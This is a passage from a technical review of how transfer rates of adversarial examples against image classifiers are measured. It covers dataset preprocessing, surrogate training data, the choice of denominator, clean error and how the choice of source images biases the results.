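The budget was 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Normally trained networks found every version in the table about equally easy. The robust accuracy of adversarially trained ones ranged over 15 points on MNIST and 46 on CIFAR-10. At saturation level 16 the defended network kept nearly every correct answer under attack, although its training method was the same as on the original photographs. (Beyond level 64 the normal accuracy falls sharply too, so the strongest saturation probably does destroy information.)

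Camera settings can have a similar effect. Ding and colleagues brightened or darkened CIFAR-10 images with gamma correction, which raises each pixel value to a power, using powers from 0.6 to 1.4. The accuracy of normally trained networks hardly changed, while both the accuracy and the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks varied widely. A defence might therefore score noticeably better or worse on a dataset made with a different camera or preprocessing step.

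It may seem odd that robustness can change so much when the task does not. Ding and colleagues give a simple case in which it must. Let each image be a random point with $d$ pixel values between 0 and 1, and let the label depend only on whether the first value exceeds 1/2. The ideal classifier makes no mistakes, and an attacker with budget $\epsilon$ can change its answer only when the first value lies within $\epsilon$ of 1/2. This happens for a share $2\epsilon$ of the images, or 6.3% at 8/255. Now rearrange the images, one to one, so that the label depends on whether the average of all the values exceeds 1/2. The ideal classifier still makes no mistakes on unchanged images. But an attacker who moves every value by $\epsilon$ moves the average by $\epsilon$ too, and the average of thousands of random values is almost always very close to 1/2. Ding and colleagues show that the attack succeeds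 on at least

$$1 - \frac{1}{4d\epsilon^2}$$

of the images. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, with $d = 3{,}072$, this is 92%, and the exact share is close to 100%.

Ding and colleagues could not fully explain their results on real images. One possible explanation was that saturated pixel values sit at the edge of the permitted range, which leaves the attacker less room, but robust accuracy barely changed when they let the attack go outside the range. Another was that saturation moves the classes further apart. Robustness did correlate with the distance between classes, but distance didn't fully account for it. When they rescaled the original and rounded MNIST so that the average distance between classes matched that of a smoothed version, robust accuracy still differed, at 91.3% on the smoothed digits, 94.6% on the originals and 98.6% on the rounded ones.

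How hard a dataset is to classify also does not predict how robust models trained on it will be. Ding and colleagues made a version of Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, that keeps only the edges. The edge version is harder to classify, with a normal accuracy of 88.3% against 92.7% for the full pictures. Yet the network adversarially trained on the edge version had a robust accuracy of 86.6%, against 65.3% for the one trained on the full pictures. A researcher who picks a harder dataset to make a robustness test more demanding may therefore make it less demanding.

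These results are not transfer rates, because the attacker had full access to the target. They are relevant to transfer only by analogy, since transfer also depends on where decision boundaries lie relative to the inputs. Each version of the data also had its own models, and a surrogate trained on altered data has its own boundaries, so its examples might transfer more or less often than before. The results are still a reason for caution when comparing papers. If one reports a low transfer rate on MNIST and another a high one on CIFAR-10, the gap could be due as much to the distribution of pixel values as to the attacks or the defences.

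### Different training data for surrogate and target

Most published transfer rates apply to an attacker who has the target's training data. In *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) reviewed 18 earlier attacks, including I-FGSM and MI-FGSM, and found that nearly all of the evaluations used surrogates and targets that shared training data and class labels. A company that keeps its model secret would probably keep its training data secret too, so Jalwana and colleagues think these results overstate the threat.

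To remove the overlap, Jalwana and colleagues scraped about two million pictures for the ImageNet class names from services such as Flickr and Google. They trained their surrogates on subsets of these, with about 1,000 training pictures per class and at most 25 classes, ten of which are not ImageNet classes. They then trained a generator, a network that turns random noise into a perturbation, to fool a group of surrogates at once. Its perturbations are universal, meaning the attacker can add the same one to many images. The targets were the standard ImageNet classifiers ResNet-50, VGG-13 and MobileNet-V2. For comparison, they repeated the attack using as surrogates ready-made ImageNet models of the same designs.

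| Surrogates | Scraped data, 14 classes | Scraped data, 24 classes | ImageNet data, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 | 40.33 | 53.89 | 57.80 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, VGG-11, VGG-16 | 54.71 | 57.13 | 67.50 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 61.02 | 58.11 | 71.93 |

The figures are average drops in the targets' accuracy, in per cent, not transfer rates. The number of classes is 25 in the text but 24 in the results. In all three rows, surrogates that shared the target's data and classes reduced its accuracy more than the 24-class surrogates did, by 4, 10 and 14 points.

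It is uncertain how much of this comes from the data, since the ImageNet surrogates also had about forty times as many classes, and the number of classes seems to matter on its own. With the three surrogates in the top row, going from 2 to 24 classes on scraped data raised the drop from 33.63 to 53.89, about 20 points, while moving to ImageNet added only 4. In the bottom row, though, more classes on scraped data made the attack slightly weaker.

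The results also look quite noisy. Jalwana and colleagues ran the attack in the other direction too, from ImageNet surrogates to targets trained on scraped data. Adding ResNet-34 to the three surrogates in the top row raised the drop from 27.31 to 58.34 against the 24-class targets, but lowered it from 43.87 to 32.14 against the 14-class targets. Differences of 10 points are hard to trust when one extra surrogate can shift the result by 31. They also don't state a perturbation budget for these attacks, so their absolute figures are hard to compare with other results. I think the direction of the effect is fairly likely to be right, but its size is unknown.

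Readers of a published transfer rate need to know what training data the attacker had. If the surrogate and target were both trained on ImageNet, the rate applies to an attacker who has the target's dataset, however the experimenter picked the test images. Using test images from elsewhere would make the inputs more realistic, but the attacker would still have that advantage.

### The "ImageNet-compatible" set

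Papers on transfer between ImageNet classifiers very often use the same 1,000 images, usually called the "ImageNet-compatible dataset", but they disagree on what it is. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the dataset of the NIPS 2017 adversarial competition. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Liang, Cao and Xiao, 2026) also traces it to the competition, but says its images come from ILSVRC 2012, the edition of ImageNet used to train most standard classifiers.

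The organisers' report contradicts the second account. They wanted a task that was hard enough to be interesting, that existing classifiers could already handle, and whose images no participant had used before. ImageNet met the first two conditions but not the third, so they collected images that fit the ImageNet classes but had never appeared in a public dataset. This is why the set is "compatible" with ImageNet rather than part of it.

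The organisers put together two sets of images. They gave participants 1,000 images at the start, called the DEV set, to develop attacks and defences on, and kept another 5,000 secret to evaluate the final entries. The set of 1,000 in later papers matches the DEV set, so the field's usual test set was originally meant for development. Researchers have also used this fixed public set for a long time, so they risk tuning their attacks to it.

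The organisers labelled the new images by running a pretrained ImageNet model on them and then checking its labels by hand. If they dropped the images the model got wrong instead of relabelling them, then that model classifies every image in the set correctly. A random sample of photographs would include some that it gets wrong, and probably more that it only just gets right. We would expect clean error to be higher on such a sample. We would also expect a higher transfer rate, because images near a decision boundary are easier to push across it. The size of the difference is unknown, and it would depend on how closely the models in a study resemble the one that supplied the labels.

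A reader who thinks the images are a sample of ILSVRC 2012 would expect the same transfer rates on the ImageNet validation images, and might attribute any difference to the attack. The reader could also be confused about whether the target model has seen the images before. Classifiers trained only on ILSVRC 2012 cannot have seen these images, which were new in 2017. Recent models trained on large collections of web images may have, and Liang and colleagues test some multimodal language models too.

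Each image is 299 by 299 pixels and, as Zhang and colleagues note, comes with a true label and a target label for targeted attacks. The size suits Inception v3, but many other networks normally take 224 by 224, so an experimenter may have to resize the images and should say whether they did so before or after the attack. The set has 1,000 images for 1,000 possible classes, an average of one per class, which is far too few to tell whether transfer is more common for some classes than for others. For their second dataset, Liang and colleagues drew 100 images at random from each of the ten classes of CIFAR-10. That sample comes from a clearly defined population, and another researcher can draw a new one in the same way.

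## Filtering the inputs and choosing the denominator

After choosing the source images, the experimenter has to decide which ones to count when calculating the transfer rate. The target model misclassifies some images before any attack, and on others the attack fails even against the surrogate. Researchers use at least five rules for handling these images, and different rules can give clearly different transfer rates for the same experiment.

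### Five rules and one example

Every rule takes the same average as $R(s, t, a, D)$, but over its own set $A$ of source images. Write $C_m$ for the images in $D$ that model $m$ labels correctly before the attack. The set $A$ can then be

- all inputs, $D$;
- the inputs that the target gets right, $C_t$;
- the inputs that both models get right, $C_s \cap C_t$;
- the inputs that both models get right and on which the attack fools the surrogate, $\{x \in C_s \cap C_t : s(a_s(x)) \neq y\}$;
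- the jointly correct set, $\bigcap_{m \in M} C_m$, where $M$ contains every model in the study.

Suppose that someone attacks 1,000 images with these results (the numbers are invented):

| Source images | Number | Target wrong after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right before the attack, surrogate fooled | 700 | 350 |
| Both models right before the attack, surrogate not fooled | 60 | 6 |
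| Only the target right before the attack | 40 | 20 |
| Target wrong before the attack | 200 | 190 |

The transfer rate is 56.6% (566 of 1,000) over all inputs, 47.0% (376 of 800) over the images that the target classified correctly before the attack, and 46.8% (356 of 760) over those that both models classified correctly. This last set depends on which other models are in the study. The rate is 50.0% over the 700 images on which the attack fooled the surrogate. The experimenter could also report the rise over the clean error, which is 56.6% minus 20.0%, or 36.6 points. This is slightly less than the 37.6 points contributed by the 376 newly misclassified images, because the attack also happened to correct ten images that the target had originally misclassified.

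The right figure depends on its use. A company that wants to know how often its classifier will be wrong if someone attacks every input needs the 56.6%. The 47.0% is the chance that the attack turns a right answer into a wrong one. The 50.0% applies to an attacker who first tries each example on his surrogate and discards the failures, which he can do without querying the target.

Requiring the surrogate to classify each image correctly as well makes almost no difference here, but it excludes images that are already on the wrong side of the surrogate's decision boundary before the attack begins. Raising the surrogate's loss on those images may only push them deeper into the wrong region.

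### How clean error enters a published rate

Let $c$ be the target's clean error, $r$ the share of its right answers that the attack turns wrong, and $k$ the share of its wrong answers that stay wrong. The rate over all inputs is

$$R_D = (1 - c)\,r + c\,k,$$

which in the example is $0.8 \times 0.47 + 0.2 \times 0.95 = 0.566$. A reader who has only $R_D$ can't recover $r$. With the clean error as well, the reader can get close, since $k$ is usually near 1.

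*NatADiff* (2025), a paper on an attack that generates images with a diffusion model, makes this possible by including a row for unchanged images in its table of success rates. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, PGD has a success rate of 10.5% against ViT-H, a large vision transformer. But ViT-H also gets 10.9% of the unchanged images wrong, so PGD caused no net increase in errors. Over the eight targets other than ResNet-50 itself, PGD's average success rate is 7.3%, and the average error on unchanged images is 5.7%. Without the row for unchanged images, a reader would probably conclude that PGD fooled about one image in fourteen.

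Clean error also makes attacks look more alike than they are. Against ViT-H, two other attacks in the same table, NCF and DiffAttack, have success rates of 17.2% and 28.4%, so DiffAttack looks about 1.7 times as effective. Subtracting the clean error leaves 6.3 and 17.5 points, a ratio of 2.8.

The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues uses the all-inputs rule, calculating the success rate over all the adversarial examples made from the ImageNet-compatible set. Their definition of an adversarial example requires the target model to classify the source image correctly, but their success rate formula does not. *CAAD 2018* (2018), an entry to a later attack competition, also used all 1,000 of these images for benchmarking.

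The rule matters most for AT, an adversarially trained model and one of the five defences that Wang and colleagues tested. The table compares AT with VGG-16, which has no defence, and with HGD, a denoising defence.

| Attack | VGG-16 | AT | HGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 36.5% | 39.7% | 5.9% |
| FGSM | 54.6% | 40.0% | 8.8% |
| MI-FGSM | 57.9% | 40.6% | 17.9% |
| ADA (trains a generator) | 89.4% | 38.4% | 1.4% |
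| BSR (shuffles and rotates parts of the image) | 96.8% | 44.8% | 84.7% |
| DRA (retrains the surrogate first) | 96.8% | 70.8% | 93.2% |

Switching from I-FGSM to BSR raises the measured transfer rate by 60 points on VGG-16 and by 5 on AT. Many of the other attacks in the benchmark also score close to 40% on AT, most likely because AT gets nearly 40% of the images wrong with no attack. The tables have no row for unchanged images, so AT's clean error on these 1,000 images is unknown, but the attack results give an upper bound. Every rate in the AT column includes the images that were wrong before the attack and stay wrong, so their share, $ck$, cannot exceed the lowest rate, which is ADA's 38.4%. If 95% of the wrong answers stay wrong, the clean error is at most about 40%.

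The published figures give no lower limit, but a clean error in the high thirties is plausible given the results for similar models. Wang and colleagues take AT from a 2020 paper on fast adversarial training. The ImageNet model released with that paper is a ResNet-50, according to *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (2024), which attacked the version trained with a budget of 4/255. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports an accuracy of 60.59% on unchanged images for another adversarially trained ResNet-50, a clean error of 39.4%. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021) shows that even mild adversarial training raises the clean error of ResNet-50 on the ImageNet validation images, from 23.9% with normal training to 28.0% with a small training budget. None of these figures was measured on both the benchmark's own model and its own images,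 so the near match between 39.4% and 39.7% may be partly coincidence.

If AT's clean error is 38% and it still misclassifies all of those images under attack, clean error accounts for 38 of the 39.7 points under I-FGSM. Of the images AT classified correctly before the attack, I-FGSM then fooled it on only 2.7%, MI-FGSM on 4.2% and DRA on 53%. If the clean error is only 30%, the I-FGSM figure rises to 14%. AT would then have to classify a sizeable group of images correctly but get them wrong after almost any change of 16/255, which would also keep the column nearly constant. I think the first case is closer to the truth, but running AT once on the 1,000 unchanged images would settle it.

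The choice of denominator could reverse the order of two defences. Under MI-FGSM, HGD looks far better than AT, with 17.9% wrong answers against 40.6%. But HGD was wrong on only 1.4% of the images under ADA, so its clean error must be very small, and MI-FGSM must have changed at least about 16% of its correct answers to wrong ones. If AT's clean error is 38%, the same attack changed only 4% of AT's correct answers. AT would then be harder to fool with this attack, although HGD would still be the better choice for a user who just wants the right label.

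Clean error hardly affects targeted success rates, because a target model that already misclassifies an image seldom gives it the particular wrong label that the attacker chose. Wang and colleagues also ran nine targeted attacks that transform the input image, and eight of them had success rates of 0.2% or less on AT.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, lists accuracy on unchanged images beside accuracy under attack. One of its entries, a large network called WideResNet-94-16, gets 93.68% of unchanged images right and 73.71% under attack, so about 6 of the 26 percentage points of error were there before the attack. For a transfer experiment, it would be even better to publish four counts: right answers that stayed right, right answers that turned wrong, wrong answers that stayed wrong, and wrong answers that turned right. In the invented example, these are 424, 376,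 190 and 10.

### Removing what the target gets wrong

Researchers usually remove clean error by dropping the images that the target misclassifies. *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (2018), which proposes a defence that moves some of an image's pixels around, does this separately for each classifier, so every classifier starts at 100% accuracy. ResNet-50 classified only about three quarters of the 1,000 selected images correctly, so its results leave out about a quarter of them, and another classifier's results would leave out a different group. The rates for two targets in the same table are therefore measured on different sets of images, and the weaker classifier may have the easier set because more of its difficult images have been dropped.

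When the target has a defence, the experimenter also has to decide whether to keep the images that the classifier gets right with the defence or without it. The pixel deflection paper kept the images that the classifier got right without the defence. With the defence on, ResNet-50 misclassified 1.7% of these images before any attack. That is small compared with the 20.1% error under FGSM, but a defence that blurs or redraws images more heavily could cause many more errors on unattacked images.

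Filters differ even between studies that share images and code. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* uses images from the same 2017 competition and Wang and colleagues' TransferAttack software, but tests most attacks on 500 "clean-correct" samples. The two filters might give similar rates for a target like VGG-16, but for one like AT, the rate could be about 40% with one filter and below 5% with the other.

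### Counting only examples that fool the surrogate

If an experimenter drops the images on which the attack fails to fool the surrogate, the denominator depends on the attack, which can make a weak attack look better than it is. Suppose a second attack in the invented example fools the surrogate on only 100 of the 760 images, and 60 of those also fool the target. Its transfer rate is 60%, compared with 50% for the first attack, even though the first attack fooled the target on 350 images.

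Kurakin and colleagues used this rule when they found that FGSM transferred better than I-FGSM. One-step attacks usually fool the surrogate less often than iterative ones, so FGSM's ten-point lead would probably be smaller if all attacked images were counted.

In the benchmark, FGSM fooled the surrogate, ResNet-50, on 49.2% of the images (492), while VGG-16 misclassified 54.6% of the same examples. VGG-16 therefore misclassified at least 54 examples that had failed to fool ResNet-50. The published totals are consistent with a transfer rate anywhere from 8% to 100% over the 492 examples that did fool ResNet-50. The low end is unlikely, since it would require VGG-16 to be wrong on every example that ResNet-50 got right, but only results for individual images could narrow the range properly.

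### The jointly correct set

Studies that compare many models often keep only the images that every model classifies correctly, so that all targets are tested on the same images and have a clean error of zero. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses this filter for its benchmark, TA-Bench. It draws 5,000 images at random from the ImageNet validation images that all of its target models classify correctly, and promises to publish the file names so that others can test on the same set. The main comparison uses ten models, from ResNet-50 to recent vision transformers, each as both surrogate and target.

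Li and colleagues report the target's accuracy on the adversarial examples instead of a success rate. They reason that a proper success rate often requires every target to classify the source images correctly, which would make it hard to add a model later. For the original ten models the two measures are equivalent. The 5,000 images were chosen because all ten classified them correctly, so an accuracy of 87.79% means a success rate of 12.21%. An eleventh model may misclassify some of these images before the attack, and those errors would lower its reported accuracy. The table should therefore also list a new model's clean accuracy on the same 5,000 images.

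The target's usual preprocessing can affect the filter too. Many ImageNet classifiers resize an image and crop its edges before classifying it, but earlier transfer experiments often skipped one or both steps. Li and colleagues found that including them raised the targets' average accuracy under I-FGSM from 86.16% to 87.79%. They take this as evidence that earlier evaluations overstated the danger. Part of the difference could also be clean error, since a model may get an unchanged image right only when it is cropped. The experimenter should prepare the unchanged images for the filter exactly the same way as the adversarial examples.

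The main drawback of a jointly correct set is that its images are unusually easy. An image that some model gets wrong is likely to lie near other models' decision boundaries too, so removing such images should usually lower the transfer rate, though it may not for every pair of models.

The set also changes whenever a model joins the study. Suppose a weak third model joins the invented example and classifies only 500 of the 760 images correctly, so the other 260 drop out. If the attack had fooled the target on 190 of the 500 and 166 of the 260, the transfer rate falls from 46.8% to 38.0%, even though the surrogate, the target and the attack are unchanged.

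The share of images that every model classifies correctly cannot exceed the weakest model's accuracy. Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023), in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, used 100 ImageNet images that all 48 of their models classified correctly. One was an adversarially trained ResNet-50 whose accuracy they describe as low. If it was about as accurate as the one in *Defense That Attacks*, it excluded at least 39% of all images for the other 47 models too. The study's results for two ordinary networks therefore apply only to images that an unrelated and much weaker classifier also got right. The weak model may be correct by only a small margin on many of the remaining images, which would make it look easier to fool than the others.

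For an experiment with a few models of similar accuracy, I think the jointly correct set is a reasonable choice. If the pool includes a very weak model, it seems better to build the set without it and report its clean error separately.

### Distortion instead of a fixed budget

Maho and colleagues raise a more basic objection to success rates, which applies whatever the denominator. Suppose one model is robust, so that only a large change fools it, and another is weak. An attacker who uses the robust model as the surrogate will fool the weak one nearly every time, but perhaps only because the changes are so large. With the weak model as the surrogate, the changes will be too small to fool the robust one. Maho and colleagues conclude that we can't tell from the success rate alone whether the surrogate pointed the attack in a useful direction.

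They therefore keep only the direction of each change and ask how far along it one has to go before the target's answer becomes wrong. The distortion of an example is the Euclidean length of the change divided by the square root of the number of pixel values, which is roughly the average change per value. They then compare the transfer attack with two others on the same target: a white-box attack, and a black-box attack that finds its way by sending the target up to 2,000 queries. With $\bar{d}$ for the average distortion over the images, their score comes to

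$$T = \frac{\bar{d}_{\text{transfer}} - \bar{d}_{\text{query}}}{\bar{d}_{\text{white-box}} - \bar{d}_{\text{query}}}.$$

A score of 1 means the transfer attack needs only as much distortion as the white-box attack, and 0 means it needs as much as the query attack. If the average distortion is 0.2 for the white-box attack and 10 for the query attack, a transfer attack's score is 0.61 if it needs 4 and −0.51 if it needs 15.

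The results are less alarming than most success rates. With a randomly chosen surrogate, the average score was below zero. Using the best single surrogate for a target raised the average above zero, but it stayed below 0.5. The best surrogate also varied by image. Even with many surrogates to choose from, the best one overall was the best for only about 60% of the images.

The example of the robust surrogate applies mainly to attacks that stop at the surrogate's decision boundary, as HopSkipJump does. Most transfer studies use the same perturbation budget on every surrogate for I-FGSM and similar attacks, so larger changes can't explain a higher transfer rate from a robust surrogate. Results at a single budget can still mislead, because two attacks with the same transfer rate at 16/255 may differ widely at 4/255.

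Their score also has problems. To find the smallest distortion that works, the experimenter needs an oracle or a line search that queries the target. Maho and colleagues acknowledge that no real attacker has such an oracle and suggest that a few queries would be enough. But in a pure transfer attack, the attacker cannot query the target and has to fix the size of the change in advance. The comparison with the query attack is also uneven, because a transfer attack that needs more distortion may still be the greater danger to a service that would detect 2,000 queries. A few images that need very large distortions can also raise the average substantially. If 99 images need a distortion of 2 and one needs 300, the average is about 5. The score also covers only images that the target classifies correctly, so the experimenter still has to choose a filter.

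When the attacker cannot query the target model, a simpler remedy is to report the error rate at several budgets. *Defense That Attacks* does this for direct attacks on its own defended models. Its adversarially trained ResNet-50 misclassifies 39.4% of the images when they are unchanged, 54.7% under PGD with a budget of 1/255, 68.5% at 2/255 and 91.9% at 5/255. The 39.4% is the error rate at a budget of zero, so a table like this includes the clean error.

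## Easy and hard images within one dataset

Two experimenters who use the same dataset, filter and denominator can still get different transfer rates if one happens to pick more images that are easy to attack. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021), in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, measured how large this effect can be on ImageNet. They attacked every suitable image instead of a sample, so they could group the images afterwards and compare the groups using the same models and attacks.

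### Attacking 19,025 images

The study used seven classifiers: AlexNet, SqueezeNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, and the vision transformers ViT-B and ViT-L. AlexNet and SqueezeNet are relatively inaccurate. The source images were the 19,025 of 50,000 ImageNet validation images that all seven classified correctly. Each model was the surrogate for the other six, giving 42 surrogate-target pairs.

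The attacks were PGD, MI-FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner attack (CW), which searches for a change with a small Euclidean length. Each attack pushed the surrogate towards a randomly chosen wrong class, but any wrong label from the target counted as a transfer. Each attack was tried on 19,025 images for each of 42 surrogate-target pairs, or 799,050 attempts per attack. Across the three attacks, 825,005 examples transferred. The average transfer rate was 22% for PGD, 14% for CW and 67% for MI-FGSM.

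These rates are a poor guide to the rates in other experiments. The perturbation budget was 38/255, more than twice the usual 16/255. Ozbulak and colleagues also tested the example on the other six models after every step of the attack and kept the smallest change that worked. An example that fooled the target at step 12 but not at step 50 therefore counted as a success, although an attacker who can't query the target wouldn't know to stop at step 12. If an attack failed, they tried again with another wrong class, up to five times. The models are also old, since even the vision transformers date from 2020. But every image got the same treatment, so the comparison between groups of images is more trustworthy than the rates.

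### Images that change class without an attack

To find images that might be easy to attack, Ozbulak and colleagues disturbed each source image without attacking it, keeping every change within the same limit of 38/255. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10, in up to eleven attempts. They repeatedly moved every pixel value up or down by 1 at random. They also added the same amount, from −38 to 38, to every pixel value, which they call a change in contrast although it changes the brightness. They counted an image as fragile if any disturbance changed the label from any of the seven models. They found 9,615 fragile images and 9,410 others.

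| Surrogate | Target | All images | Fragile images | Other images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | AlexNet | 23% | 42% | 5% |
| AlexNet | SqueezeNet | 48% | 75% | 24% |
| ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | 32% | 51% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | 28% | 44% | 14% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-B | 4% | 7% | 0% |
| ViT-B | SqueezeNet | 37% | 64% | 10% |
| ViT-B | ViT-L | 45% | 59% | 30% |
| ViT-L | ViT-B | 67% | 81% | 53% |

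The table gives transfer rates for PGD. Over all 42 pairs, the average is about 36% for fragile images and 9% for the others. (The two halves don't always add up exactly. For AlexNet and SqueezeNet they combine to about 50%, against a published 48%, but this is small beside a gap of 51 points.)

With the same surrogate, attack and dataset, the choice between fragile images and the rest can change which of two targets looks more robust. On fragile images, adversarial examples made on ViT-B fooled SqueezeNet 64% of the time and ViT-L 59%. On the other images, they fooled SqueezeNet 10% of the time and ViT-L 30%.

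Some of the transfer from fragile images may have little to do with the surrogate. Gaussian noise alone changed SqueezeNet's label on 36% of the source images, while PGD examples from ResNet-50 fooled SqueezeNet on 43%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the noise was larger than a typical PGD change and each image was tested with noise several times. Still, a target that mislabels so many noisy images will also mislabel many adversarial examples for the same reason. An experimenter can check for this by adding random noise of the same size as the adversarial changes and reporting the target's error on both the noisy and the clean images.

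Most images were neither very easy nor very hard. Ozbulak and colleagues counted how many of the 42 pairs gave a successful transfer for each image, and averaged this count over the three attacks. The average was below 5 for 585 images (3%) and above 25 for 1,743 (9%).

Idika and Akturk (2021), in *Attack-Centric Approach for Evaluating Transferability of Adversarial Samples in Machine Learning Models*, report a similar spread on a smaller scale. They ran 40 variants of 17 attacks on 500 CIFAR-10 images with three small networks. Most images were sensitive to roughly ten of the 40 variants, but 23 images fooled every target regardless of the attack or surrogate. These 23 may be images that all three networks misclassify without any attack, rather than fragile ones. Idika and Akturk do not mention removing images that the networks already got wrong, and even the best of the three misclassified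 14% of unchanged test images, which would be about 70 of the 500.

### Distance to the decision boundary

The margin, the distance from an image to the target's decision boundary, likely explains the gap between fragile and other images. An image with a small margin needs a smaller perturbation to cross the boundary, and it can cross in more directions.

Suppose that the boundary is flat near the image and that the attack moves the image by a length of 10. If the boundary is 2 away, the image crosses whenever the push points within about 78 degrees of the shortest route. If the boundary is 8 away, the push has to point within about 37 degrees of it. In general the image crosses when

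$$\cos\theta > \frac{m}{r},$$

where $m$ is the margin, $r$ the length of the push and $\theta$ the angle between the push and the shortest route.

The direction of a perturbation matters for transfer because the attacker computes it on the surrogate, whose shortest path to a decision boundary differs from the target's. If an image is close to the target's boundary, the perturbation can be further from the target's shortest path and still change the label. Random noise is an extreme case because it is chosen without using any model's boundary. If noise changes an image's label, a region with another label is probably close to the image in many directions.

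Ozbulak and colleagues found that images that transferred between more model pairs tended to need smaller changes, which fits this account. The size of the smallest change that fooled any target correlated with the image's transfer count at −0.67 when measured by Euclidean length and −0.61 when measured by the largest change to a pixel value.

### The ratio of the two highest probabilities

Measuring an image's margin directly takes an attack or a search, so Ozbulak and colleagues looked for a substitute that needs only the model's answer on the unchanged image. One of their measures is the ratio of the second-highest class probability to the highest:

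$$Q = \frac{p_{(2)}}{p_{(1)}}.$$

$Q$ is 0.9 if a model gives 50% to "wolf" and 45% to "husky", and about 0.01 if it gives them 98% and 1%. Networks usually turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function. $Q$ then equals $e^{-g}$, where $g$ is the gap between the two highest scores, so a high $Q$ means a small gap.

The correlation between $Q$ and an image's transfer count was 0.58 for PGD, 0.57 for CW and 0.42 for MI-FGSM. A simpler measure, one minus the highest probability, had similar correlations of 0.61, 0.57 and 0.43. Based on the squared correlations, a straight-line relation with $Q$ accounts for about a third of the variance in transfer count for PGD and CW, and 18% for MI-FGSM.

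One reason is that a gap in scores is not a distance. For small changes, the margin is roughly

$$m \approx \frac{g}{\lVert \nabla_x g \rVert},$$

the gap divided by how fast it can shrink as the image changes. Two images with the same $Q$ can have very different margins if the scores change steeply around one and slowly around the other. $Q$ also contains no information about how well the surrogate's push lines up with the target's boundary. And each image has seven values of $Q$, one per model, but Ozbulak and colleagues do not say which they used or whether they combined them.

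$Q$ works much better for groups of images than these correlations suggest, because differences between individual images average out. Ozbulak and colleagues sorted the images by $Q$ and repeatedly drew random samples from each end. The table gives average transfer rates for two pairs.

| Surrogate and target | Attack | Lowest tenth of $Q$ | All images | Highest tenth of $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
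| DenseNet-121 to VGG-16 | PGD | 5.4% | 33.6% | 75.4% |
| DenseNet-121 to VGG-16 | CW | 0.8% | 16.7% | 55.8% |
| DenseNet-121 to VGG-16 | MI-FGSM | 80.0% | 90.5% | 95.6% |
| ViT-L to ViT-B | PGD | 52.6% | 67.2% | 86.0% |
| ViT-L to ViT-B | CW | 12.3% | 26.7% | 56.9% |
| ViT-L to ViT-B | MI-FGSM | 78.4% | 84.6% | 91.2% |

PGD's transfer rate from DenseNet-121 to VGG-16 was 14 times as high in the top tenth of images as in the bottom tenth. Successful examples in the top tenth also needed smaller changes, with the largest change to a pixel value averaging about 10/255, compared with 23/255 in the bottom tenth. The true difference is probably larger, because the bottom-tenth average covers only the few images that transferred within the budget.

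The choice of images matters less for MI-FGSM here because it succeeds on most of them. It also changes the images more than PGD does under the same budget. For successful examples from DenseNet-121 to VGG-16, the average Euclidean lengths of the perturbations correspond to a typical change of about 13/255 per pixel value for MI-FGSM and 5/255 for PGD. With a smaller budget, MI-FGSM would fail more often, and its gap between easy and hard images might look more like PGD's.

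When attacks are transferred from DenseNet-121 to VGG-16, MI-FGSM's lead over PGD is 75 points in the lowest tenth of $Q$ and 20 in the highest, so a test set of mostly easy images would make momentum look much less helpful than it is on hard ones. The order of the attacks seems to depend less on the choice of images. Ozbulak and colleagues published these figures for seven model pairs, and in every pair the three attacks have the same order at both ends of $Q$. But the three attacks are very different, so this is weak evidence that the order would hold for attacks whose rates are only a point or two apart.

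### Evidence from medical images and newer models

In *Influence of Control Parameters and the Size of Biomedical Image Datasets*, Kovalev and Voynov (2019) also found that confident predictions are harder to overturn, using direct attacks on medical images. They trained Inception v3 on eight tasks with chest X-rays or microscope images of tumour tissue. They then grouped the correctly classified images by highest class probability and attacked each group with a form of PGD. The success rate fell sharply above a probability of 0.95, most clearly in two of the tissue datasets. They suggest that an image classified with confidence may be surrounded by a larger region of the same class.

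Part of this drop could come from the attack. The paper's printed update moves the image in proportion to the gradient of the network's output for the class, whereas standard PGD uses only the gradient's sign. If that output is a probability $p$, its gradient in a two-class task contains the factor $p(1-p)$, which is 0.24 at a probability of 0.6 and about 0.01 at 0.99. The attack would then take much smaller steps on the most confident images and could run out of steps before reaching a boundary that isn't especially far away. The result also concerns an attacker with full access to the network, so it is relevant to transfer only through the target's margin.

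Nobody seems to have repeated the noise test on newer classifiers, but Liang, Liu and Pun (2026), in *OTI*, tested a related idea on several. Their measure, object texture intensity, is the total amount of detail in an image's main object, divided by the size of the image. It needs no classifier. A separate network marks the object, and a standard edge filter measures the detail. A small or blurry object gets a low value. In one of their examples, murky underwater photographs of sturgeon were easier to attack than clear ones taken above water.

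They ranked all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and attacked them with a budget of 10/255, using ResNet-50 and a vision transformer as surrogates. The eight targets included ConvNeXt-B, Swin-B and BEiT-B, which are newer than most of the models in the 2021 study. The average success rate was 13.39% higher (apparently in percentage points) on the tenth of images with the lowest values than on randomly chosen images. The difference was 12.24% against six adversarially trained models, and 6.79% for targeted attacks with a budget of 16/255.

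So easy and hard images still exist for newer models, but the size of the effect is uncertain, partly because the results come from a single run. Liang and colleagues also calculate success over all images and do not mention removing the target's clean errors. They say that small objects and weak textures make an image harder to classify, so the low-value images probably include more clean errors. Suppose the attack flips half of the target's correct answers and leaves its wrong answers wrong. If the clean error is 20% on random images and 30% on low-value ones, the measured success rate is 60% on the random images and 65% on the low-value ones, even though the attack is equally effective on both sets.

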